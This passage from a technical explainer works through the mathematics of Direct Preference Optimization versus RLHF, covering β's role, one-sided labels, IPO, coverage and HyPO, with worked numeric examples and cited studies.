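∇L = −β · E[ σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)) ].

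(The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper has the two answers the other way round inside σ, a slip that would put most weight on pairs already in the right order. Their main text has the version above, as does Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.)

The bracket on the right raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales this update. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair has a weight of 0.12 if the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as large, if it is 2 lower.

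These weights also determine where training settles. Suppose the policy has reached π* in the three-answer example with β = 1, where the implicit rewards of the third and second answers differ by 1. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model prefer the third answer 73% of the time. Those labels agree with the implicit reward and each have a weight of 0.27, while the 27% that disagree each have a weight of 0.73. The two groups push in opposite directions by equal amounts, 0.73 × 0.27 and 0.27 × 0.73, so the gap stays at 1. The majority would widen a smaller gap, and the minority would narrow a larger one. When all the labels on a pair agree, nothing opposes the push and the gap keeps growing, which weakens β's control over the policy.

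Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of DPO without the weight can make the language model degenerate. A plausible reason is that log-probabilities have no lower limit, so training with a constant weight can lower those of rejected answers indefinitely. The DPO weight instead shrinks as the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers grows.

The reference policy enters the gradient only through the weight, as the fixed difference log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x).

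"Wrongly ordered" here refers to changes in probability from the reference, whose order can differ from that of the probabilities themselves. With β = 4, the best policy in the example is about (0.41, 0.32, 0.27). The first answer is the worst and still the most common, but the implicit reward ranks all three correctly because the first has lost probability and the third has gained it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, similarly measure accuracy by how often the policy has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's, compared with the reference. They warn that a high score does not show that the policy generates better answers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) objects to the derivation by pointing to pairs whose preferred answer remains less probable.

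### Theorem 1: the log-ratio can represent every reward class

An ordinary reward model can give answers any scores, whereas the implicit reward has to come from a probability distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this restriction loses no generality, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability. Under these conditions, every reward is equivalent to one of the form β · log(π/π_ref), meaning that the two differ only by a prompt-dependent constant.

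The proof starts with any reward r, finds its best policy π*, and subtracts β · log Z(x) from r. The result is in the same class as r because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. It also equals the implicit reward of π*, by the equation for recovering the reward. In the example, this turns the rewards (0, 1, 2) into (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97). Starting from (100, 101, 102) gives the same three numbers, because log Z also rises by 100.

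Each class contains only one reward of this form. If there were two, they would differ by some f(x), and their policies would satisfy π′ = π · exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all answers gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be zero. DPO in effect sets the free constant for each prompt so that Z equals 1.

Implicit rewards are therefore not comparable between prompts. They can be identical even if every answer to one prompt is excellent and every answer to another is poor. A reward model fitted only to comparisons within prompts has no firm basis for comparing rewards between prompts either, since its data also doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards.

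The theorem covers all possible distributions over answers, but it does not prove that a particular neural network can represent the required one, or that training on a finite dataset will find it.

### The reference policy as a Bayesian prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, published a year before DPO, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and divides by a normalising constant. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, Z is the constant and π* is the posterior.

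A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. Shifting the rewards in the example to −2, −1 and 0 meets this condition without changing the best policy. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If a developer draws answers from the reference and keeps each one with a probability equal to its likelihood, 38% of the draws are kept, and the three answers occur among them in the proportions 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, as under π*. So in principle, a developer could sample from the best policy without any training. But if high-reward answers are rare under the reference, this procedure rejects nearly every draw, whereas a trained model gives such answers directly.

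In this reading, β controls how far the evidence moves the prior, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong KL penalty as a modest update. Suppose the reference policy produces one answer with a probability of one in a million, and that answer has a reward of 2 while all others have 0. With β = 1, the best policy produces that answer about seven times in a million. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time, because e²⁰ is about 485 million.

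Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the policy's KL divergence from the target, KL(π‖π*), and the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref). In the example with β = 1, the penalty rises from zero at the start of training to 0.32 at the best policy, while the divergence from the target falls from 0.33 to zero. Maximising the objective therefore requires the penalty to rise during training, up to its value at the best policy.

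RLHF and DPO have the same target distribution, π*, if they imply the same reward, but they approximate it differently. RLHF reduces KL(π‖π*) using the policy's own samples, while DPO fits the implicit-reward gaps between answers in a dataset. Both methods have their optimum at π*, but a policy that falls short of π* can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

The Bayesian reading gives a reason for the KL penalty but does not indicate how large β should be. The "evidence" is a reward that the developer chose to exponentiate, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

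### Four premises

The derivation connects DPO to the RLHF optimum under four conditions.

| Premise | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | Converting reward differences into preference probabilities |
| The reference gives every relevant answer some probability | Expressing the reward as a log-ratio |
| The policy class contains π* | Putting the trainable policy in place of π* |
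| The dataset has enough labels on enough answer pairs | Identifying π* by maximum likelihood |

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is a stronger condition than a consistent ranking. In this model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between their rewards. If people prefer answer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both log-odds are about 1. The log-odds for A over C must then be about 2, which is a preference of 88%. If people instead prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the ranking A, B, C is still consistent, but no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages.

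Wills and colleagues prove that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every such triangle of answers. Here they sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no Bradley–Terry model can match these preferences exactly, however large the network. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the one closest to the data in KL divergence. If the three pairs are equally common, the closest fit has reward gaps of about 0.68 from A to B, 0.68 from B to C and 1.37 from A to C. RLHF's reward model has the same loss and would reach the same gaps, so a failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption does not by itself make the two methods differ.

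The partition function cancels whenever preferences depend only on reward differences, even if the curve relating the two is not logistic. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of several answers, using the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats the curve as unknown. Preferences then still depend on the answers only through the difference in their log-ratios, but β can't be separated from the unknown steepness of the curve. Kallus therefore fixes a limit on the divergence from the reference policy and scales the learned policy to meet it.

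The derivation assumes that the reference policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, so does π*, however high the reward, and the log-ratio is undefined. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, so the assumption usually holds.

The premise about the policy class is less realistic. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) observe in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable entry for every answer to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset.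 If the network can represent the true reward as an implicit reward, the result is the RLHF policy. Their analysis of what happens when it cannot is one of the main objections to the claim that the two methods are equivalent.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a policy can minimise the DPO loss by agreeing with π* only on the answers in the dataset. In the three-answer example, comparing only the first and second answers determines the ratio of their probabilities but not the third answer's probability. Adding comparisons between the second and third answers determines all three probabilities, because reward differences add up. The first and third don't need to be compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies this connectivity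 as one of two factors that govern how efficiently a model learns from comparisons; the other is the margin of the preferences.

Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt and one label per pair, which is too little to determine a preference probability. In practice, DPO relies on the network to generalise from similar prompts and answers, and the derivation does not guarantee how it will do so. This leaves open how the model will treat answers outside the dataset, which is the problem of coverage.

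### Sampling pairs from the reference

Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers in each pair from π_ref before people label them. The derivation does not use this, because the Bradley–Terry model gives a preference probability for any two answers, whatever produced them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that under Bradley–Terry preferences the ideal solution can be independent of the sampling distribution, if every answer has some chance of being sampled. They call this independence fragile because it disappears for more general preferences.

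The same preferences can produce different policies, depending on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time, and β = 1. If the pairs are equally common, the fitted reward gap between A and C is 1.37, and training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to C's by 3.9. If the dataset hardly ever compares A with C, the gap approaches 2, the sum of the other two gaps, and the multiplier approaches 7.4. If it compares A with C almost exclusively, the gap approaches 1 and the multiplier approaches 2.7. A similar dependence arises when the network cannot represent π*, since Gopalan and colleagues' result weights each pair by its frequency. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses the DPO solution without assuming Bradley–Terry preferences. It finds that DPO adjusts the reference policy according to the ratio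 between the distributions of preferred and rejected answers, and concludes that DPO and RLHF may produce very different policies.

Sampling from the reference also helps with finite data. Kallus's guarantees require the dataset to cover the pairs that the reference would often produce, and pairs drawn from the reference do so automatically. Kallus adds that limiting the divergence keeps the best policy within the range of answers the reference covers. This is reassuring when β is large, but when β is small, the best policy may concentrate on answers too rare under the reference to appear in the dataset.

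If a developer reuses a public dataset and the model that generated its answers is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers and using it as the reference, which brings the reference closer to the data. Two of the experiments that introduced DPO departed from the recommended procedure. For dialogue, they used this fine-tuning method on a dataset whose answers came from an unknown language model. For summarisation, they used comparisons between answers from a different but similarly trained model.

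### Where the KL penalty went

The DPO loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly integrated through the reference model. More exactly, β and π_ref, which in RLHF appear in a penalty on the policy's samples, are part of DPO's formula for the implicit reward.

The implicit reward of an answer has the same formula as RLHF's deduction for that answer, so its average over the policy's own answers is the KL penalty. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the average is 0.18 × (−1.03) + 0.29 × (−0.03) + 0.53 × 0.97, or about 0.32. DPO uses only the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair, and never computes this average. A change to the policy that preserves those differences therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if it changes the KL divergence.

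In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls the KL distance in DPO "static", because training moves towards a solution that the dataset and β already determine. This is accurate when the four premises hold, because only π* then fits all the preference probabilities, and its KL divergence is the one that the shared objective gives for that β. If the comparisons leave some answers unconnected to the rest, many policies fit equally well, and their KL divergences can differ greatly.

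## What β controls in each method

RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, which is farther from the reference when β is smaller, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. But a training run rarely reaches that policy exactly, and β affects training differently in each method.

### RLHF: the price of a nat

In RLHF the reward model is already fixed when reinforcement learning starts, and β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a change to the policy that raises the expected reward by 1 increases the objective if it adds less than 10 nats.

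The value of β means little without the reward scale, because the best policy depends only on r/β. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, an example configuration for training a reasoning model with GRPO sets β to 0.001. Thinking Machines' user documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends starting with β at 0.1. This hundredfold difference does not show that the DPO run will stay closer to its reference.

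In RLHF, a developer can tell from the KL estimates made during training that β is poorly chosen, and can then stop the run or change β. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that changed β automatically. The new β changes the penalty from the next update onwards but does not change the rewards.

### DPO: from log-ratios to rewards

DPO has no separate reward scale. The labels determine how large the gap in implicit reward should be, and β sets the log-ratio gap the policy needs to produce it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β as mapping log-ratios to units of implicit reward, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it an inverse temperature.

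The size of the gap is easy to work out for a single pair. Suppose a share p of labellers prefers answer A to answer B, and let Δ be A's log-ratio minus B's. The average DPO loss on this pair is

L(Δ) = −p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ),

and its slope is β · (σ(βΔ) − p). The slope is zero when σ(βΔ) = p, which gives

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) / β.

If 75% of labellers prefer A to B and β = 0.1, training raises the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's by log(3)/0.1, or about 11. This multiplies the ratio itself by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. With β = 1, the log ratio rises by about 1.1 and the ratio only triples.

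RLHF has the same optimum. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A 1.1 higher than B, and dividing by β = 0.1 again gives a gap of 11 between the policy's log-ratios for A and B. In RLHF, the reward model fixes the 1.1 difference before policy training starts, whereas DPO has to widen the policy's log-ratio gap until β times that gap equals 1.1.

The noise in the labels also affects what β means. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes DPO's β as λ/s, where λ is the KL coefficient in the shared objective and s is the scale of the labellers' noise. The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets s to 1, so if s is actually 2, a DPO run with β = 0.1 solves the objective with a KL coefficient of 0.2. The labels alone are not enough to separate λ from s.

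### One-sided labels

When every label favours answer A over answer B, p = 1 and log(p/(1 − p)) is infinite, so Δ is infinite whatever the value of β. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite reward gap, and the best policy gives B a probability of zero, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this their main criticism of DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

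Preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples of them often are. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% for A. With β = 0.1, the correct gap would be about 14. But three independent labellers will all choose A 51% of the time, and when they do, the fitted gap is infinite. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them is one-sided.

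An infinite gap can occur with a finite KL. If A and B are the only answers and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, a policy that never produces B has a reverse KL of 0.69. But the policy that best fits the labels is the same at β = 0.1 and β = 100, so β no longer controls how close that policy is to the reference.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three answers and one label for each pair, so that A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained a three-parameter policy for 18,000 steps at several values of β and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Under DPO, the policy always ended up giving only A, at every β tested. The experiment isolates the effect of the loss, but it doesn't include a network that shares parameters between prompts.

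In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extended the result to a dataset of many pairs. They assumed that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy can adjust each answer's probability separately. Under these assumptions, every global minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite gap on every pair, for any positive β. In their account, β can slow the approach to this solution but cannot change it. They also point to empirical evidence that DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow without bound.

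### Why the reward model protects RLHF

RLHF fits its reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss as DPO, so when labellers always prefer one response to another, minimising the loss pushes the gap between the two rewards towards infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted and keeps the rewards finite.

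Suppose a developer stops fitting the reward model when A scores 3 points above B, a predicted preference of 95%. The optimal policy's log-ratio gap is then 3/β, however long reinforcement learning runs. That is 30 with β = 0.1 and 3 with β = 1. The developer can tune β afterwards without changing the reward model. A DPO run stopped at the same predicted preference would also have a log-ratio gap of 3/β on this pair. But DPO fits the preferences and trains the policy in a single run, so training the policy further also widens the implicit-reward gap.

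This protection comes from how people train reward models, and the RLHF objective does not guarantee it. A reward model trained to convergence on one-sided labels, with enough capacity and no regularisation, would pass the same problem on to the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that RLHF and DPO share an optimum requires the reward-model loss to have a finite minimiser, which may not exist when labels are one-sided.

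Fisch and colleagues brought the reward model back without reinforcement learning. Their method, reward distillation, first fits an ordinary reward model and then trains the policy on pairs of answers with the loss

(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − βΔ)².

In distillation from a reward model, any finite scores give Δ a finite target. One set of experiments used summaries of online posts, with training sets in which labels favoured the longer summary between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The distilled policies beat DPO when the labels favoured the longer summary half the time or less, which ran against the judge's bias towards longer summaries. On a dialogue dataset without this manipulation, distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, each winning 48.2% of direct comparisons.

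### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which needs no reward model. They began with a general objective that replaces the reward with a function Ψ of the probability that people prefer one answer to another:

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from the distribution behind the dataset. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, choosing the log-odds for Ψ gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% increases them by 0.4, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases them by 2.3. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty still affects the policy when a preference is unanimous.

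From this choice they derived a squared loss for each labelled pair:

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

The gap Δ is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. DPO keeps widening this gap however large it is, but IPO narrows it once it exceeds 1/(2β). If labellers disagree about answers A and B, and the gap is measured as A's log-ratio minus B's, labels for A pull it towards 1/(2β) and labels for B pull it towards −1/(2β). The gap settles at the weighted average, (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is the fraction of labels for A.

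| Share preferring A | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | DPO gap, β = 1 | IPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 1.10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 2.20 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.60 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 5.0 | 0.50 |

If the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and everyone prefers A, IPO's optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.993 with β = 0.1, 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.51 with β = 10. DPO's optimal policy gives A a probability of 1 for all three values of β.

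Fisch and colleagues show that IPO is a special case of reward distillation, in which the preferred answer always has a reward of 1 and the rejected answer 0. They also show that because IPO gives every pair the same target, adding evidence for a preference can oddly weaken it. Suppose A is labelled better than B, and B better than C. With β = 0.1, IPO sets both gaps to 5, which puts A and C 10 apart. Adding a label that A beats C should strengthen the preference for A, but that pair's target is also 5, and the best compromise narrows the gap between A and C to 6.7. In the summarisation experiment, distillation beat both IPO and DPO when labels favoured longer summaries half the time or less. Since IPO also has a finite target, that can't be the only reason for distillation's advantage there.

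### Early stopping and finite networks

The gap never becomes infinite in a real run, because developers train for a few passes over the data at a low learning rate and the network shares its parameters across many prompts. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting. The gap also grows more slowly as it gets larger. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, each doubling of the training time eventually adds only about 0.69/β to the gap, or about 7 when β = 0.1.

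Sharing parameters can help too. If two similar pairs have opposite labels, a network that cannot tell them apart will learn a finite gap, as it would for one pair with mixed labels. Fisch and colleagues reply that policies can have billions of parameters, far more than a dataset has pairs, so the network may be able to fit each label separately.

Early stopping does keep the gap finite, but it makes the result depend on when training stops. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively ends when the slope of its loss falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for the combined effect of gradient noise, learning-rate decay and limited training time. For a one-sided pair, the gap at that point is

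Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.0006, a value that Kruzhilov estimated for one training set-up, the gap is about 51. Reducing τ tenfold raises it to 74. So β still affects the gap, but so do the learning rate and the length of training. The formula does not include p, so an answer that 99% of people would prefer and one that 60% would prefer end with the same gap if each has a single favourable label, unless the network learns the difference from other pairs.

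The best time to stop training may differ across the dataset. Fisch and colleagues show, in a simplified model that ignores word order, that pairs with similar answers can degenerate quickly while pairs with more distinct answers remain underfitted.

### Does a higher β move the policy farther?

In DPO, a higher β keeps the fitted policy closer to the reference. β multiplies the log-ratio gap inside the loss, so when β is higher, a smaller gap is enough to explain the same labels. Thinking Machines correctly describes higher values as more conservative, and Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, associates lower values with more aggressive updates. Because β is a multiplier, it is easy to misread a higher value as strengthening the preferences and moving the policy farther from the reference. The documentation for EasyDeL, a training library, says that higher values make training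 "focus more on preference matching", which is the reverse of their effect on the fitted policy.

The mistake has some basis, because β is also a factor in the gradient. At the first step, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude β/2. Under plain gradient descent, a run with β = 0.1 therefore starts ten times as fast as one with β = 0.01, although its target gap is only a tenth as large. If training ends early enough, the run with the higher β can finish farther from the reference.

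Kruzhilov observed this with the open model Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. With a fixed learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent, the policy barely moved at the smallest values of β. The KL reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. The stopping formula predicts this rise and fall. At or below β = 2τ, the slope is already within the tolerance at the start, and the gap is largest near β = 4.6τ, which was about 0.003 in this set-up. The common starting value of 0.1 is far above that, in the range where raising β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Most developers use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which largely compensate for the size of the gradient, so the reversal appears only when β is very small.

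The learning rate and β therefore have to be chosen together. In experiments that trained models on a teacher model's reasoning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that a higher β made DPO more stable and often allowed a higher learning rate, but seemed to lower the best accuracy the model could reach. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β, which removes the extra factor of β from the gradient and leaves the optimum unchanged.

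The DPO loss is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference, because it depends only on the product of β and the gap Δ. A gap of 100 with β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 with β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov trained two policies on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback, using these two values of β and choosing learning rates to offset the difference. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one policy's KL from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov had to estimate the KL separately, whereas RLHF measures it during training.

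## Where DPO leaves the policy unconstrained

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. The dataset compares only the first two, and labellers prefer each of them half the time. The reference policy already fits these labels as well as any policy can, with a DPO loss of 0.69. But a policy of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has exactly the same loss, because the log-ratios of the first two answers have both fallen by 0.51 and the gap between them is still zero. The third answer, which appears in no comparison, has become 400 times as likely. The reverse KL is

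0.6 · log(0.3/0.4995) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.001) ≈ 2.1.

If the reference policy never gave the third answer, the KL would be infinite and the DPO loss would still be 0.69.

In RLHF, the policy (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) would produce the third answer in 40% of its samples. With β = 0.1, the training code would subtract 0.60 from the reward whenever the third answer was sampled and add 0.05 whenever either of the others was, which pushes the policy back towards the reference. DPO makes no such deduction. Even in RLHF, a reward model that greatly overrated the third answer could outweigh the deduction.

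### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn this example into a general comparison of the two methods. They assume that the reference policy generated the dataset and ask how well it covers the answers that a trained policy might give. Global coverage requires a finite number C such that

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every answer and every possible policy π. One possible policy always gives the answer that the reference finds least likely, so C is 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. In the example it is 1,000. Local coverage puts the same kind of limit only on policies within a given reverse KL of the reference. A policy with a KL of at most 0.37 can make the third answer about 100 times as likely, so the local limit at that distance is 100.

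Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO to come close to the best policy if DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference's answers. For RLHF, local coverage is enough. In both cases, the possible shortfall in the shared objective grows with the coverage limit times the reward's root mean squared error.

They also prove that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference never gives the third answer, so the best policy π* never gives it either. Consider a second policy whose implicit reward is 0.01 too low on each of the first two answers. With β = 0.1, this error lowers each answer's log-probability by 0.1, so both keep about 90% of the probability they have under π*. The other 10% goes to the third answer, which makes the reverse KL infinite. Yet the average squared error in the implicit reward is only 0.0001, and the difference between the two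 implicit rewards is exactly right. The same error moves more probability to the third answer when β is smaller, reaching 63% at β = 0.01.

Unlike an earlier counterexample by Xu and colleagues, this one does not need arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. The same failure affects IPO, whose finite target fixes the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not their sum.

DPO can also let the policy move far from the reference when the reference gives an answer a small positive probability rather than zero. In another of Song and colleagues' constructions, DPO overestimates the reward of such an answer. If the answer's probability is 1 in 10,000 and the error is 10, the average squared error is only 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy gives this answer almost every time, and the forward KL is about 91. An RLHF reward model with the same error would have the same optimal policy, so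 RLHF's protection must come partly from limits on the reward.

### The bound on RLHF's divergence

If every reward-model score lies between −R′ and R′, the optimal RLHF policy satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The reason is that the reference policy pays no penalty. A policy that does at least as well as the reference on the shared objective must therefore earn enough extra reward to cover its own penalty:

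β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ 2R′

Song and colleagues prove the bound for the exact optimum, but this argument also holds for imperfect training, as long as the objective ends no worse than it started.

The bound rules out an infinite divergence, but it is loose. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20 nats, whereas no policy in the opening example can exceed 6.9.

The theorem also assumes that reward scores are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward model's score for the third answer grew without limit, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. They make no matching assumption for DPO, where bounding the implicit reward for every answer would mean bounding how far the policy can raise any answer's probability, which is the property in question. The theorem therefore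 compares RLHF with a safeguard to DPO without one. This fairly reflects practice, because a line of code can clip a reward model's output, but nobody can check a policy's log-ratio on every possible answer.

Neither guarantee gives a useful number for a real language model. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, which makes the global limit at least 10⁴⁷⁰. The local limit can also be enormous. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy within a KL of ε can raise an answer's probability by a factor of about exp(ε/π(y|x)), which is e⁴⁰ when ε is 20 and the policy gives the answer half the time, so they assume that the local limit is reasonably small. The theory shows which method depends on coverage far from the reference, but not how much worse DPO will do.

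### Would DPO training reach such a policy?

The counterexample shows that a bad policy can have an accurate implicit reward on the covered answers, but not that training would find that policy. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could output it. Training starts at the reference, where the third answer is absent, and moves in small steps.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO could not raise the probability of an unseen answer from zero. They assume that each answer has its own score, that a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and that training on one answer barely affects the scores of others. A DPO step then changes an unseen answer's probability in proportion to its current value, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

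Their argument rules out the infinite case, but an answer with a small positive probability can still become more likely. For example, the reference policy might be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), with a label that prefers the first answer to the second. If training raises the first answer's score by 1 and lowers the second's by 1, the policy becomes about (0.41, 0.44, 0.15). The unseen third answer's probability rises by half, although its score did not change, because the common rejected answer lost more probability than the preferred one gained. With the reference policy of the opening example, the same change in scores would reduce the third answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.0006.

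Ma and colleagues also trained a small model with 20 prompts and 20 answers. They left up to 40% of the prompt–answer combinations out of the training data and saw no obvious drift towards the missing answers. They suggest that RLHF's advantage on unseen answers may come from its explicit regularisation towards the reference rather than from a flaw specific to the DPO loss.

There is direct evidence of drift in language models, which share parameters across answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers gradually declined during DPO training. Since probabilities sum to 1, answers outside the dataset must have gained the probability that these lost. The measurement doesn't show whether the answers that gained were good or bad.

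A policy with a lower DPO loss is not necessarily better. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs two policies over three answers, with DPO losses of about 0.59 and 0.64. The policy with the lower loss gives the best answer slightly more often, but it gives the worst answer much more often in place of the second best. The policy with the higher loss wins more comparisons against the original model and is also closer to it.

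### HyPO: DPO with a sampled KL penalty

Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

L_DPO + λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

Each HyPO training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples answers from the current policy and uses their log-ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL, as RLHF does with K1 in the reward. These answers need neither labels nor a reward model. If the KL stays below 2R′/β, HyPO has the same kind of guarantee as RLHF and needs only local coverage.

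They tested it on summaries of online posts, with two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

The coefficient λ was only 0.0001, so a KL of 49 nats added about 0.005 to a loss that starts at 0.69. This small penalty still cut the larger model's KL by 29%, which suggests that much of DPO's drift did little to reduce its loss. HyPO also limited the growth in KL better than DPO when the larger model was trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

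The evidence from general chat is less clear. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. But these HyPO runs also penalised long answers, so the KL term may not account for all of HyPO's advantage.

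Because HyPO samples during training, it loses part of DPO's speed advantage. The summarisation runs took four to five hours with HyPO and one to two with DPO, and the chat runs took 18 hours instead of three. HyPO's win rate on summarisation also remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one. If so, controlling the KL would close only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

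A developer can also improve coverage by sampling new pairs from the current policy and labelling them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares this approach with offline DPO in a theoretical analysis. Both methods need enough initial data to cover the best policy. Once they have it, cutting the remaining error tenfold takes offline DPO a hundred times as many comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs a fixed number of extra rounds. Each round requires new labels, which HyPO's samples do not need.

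### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one. This is called likelihood displacement, and the loss allows it for the same reason it allows the drift in the opening example.

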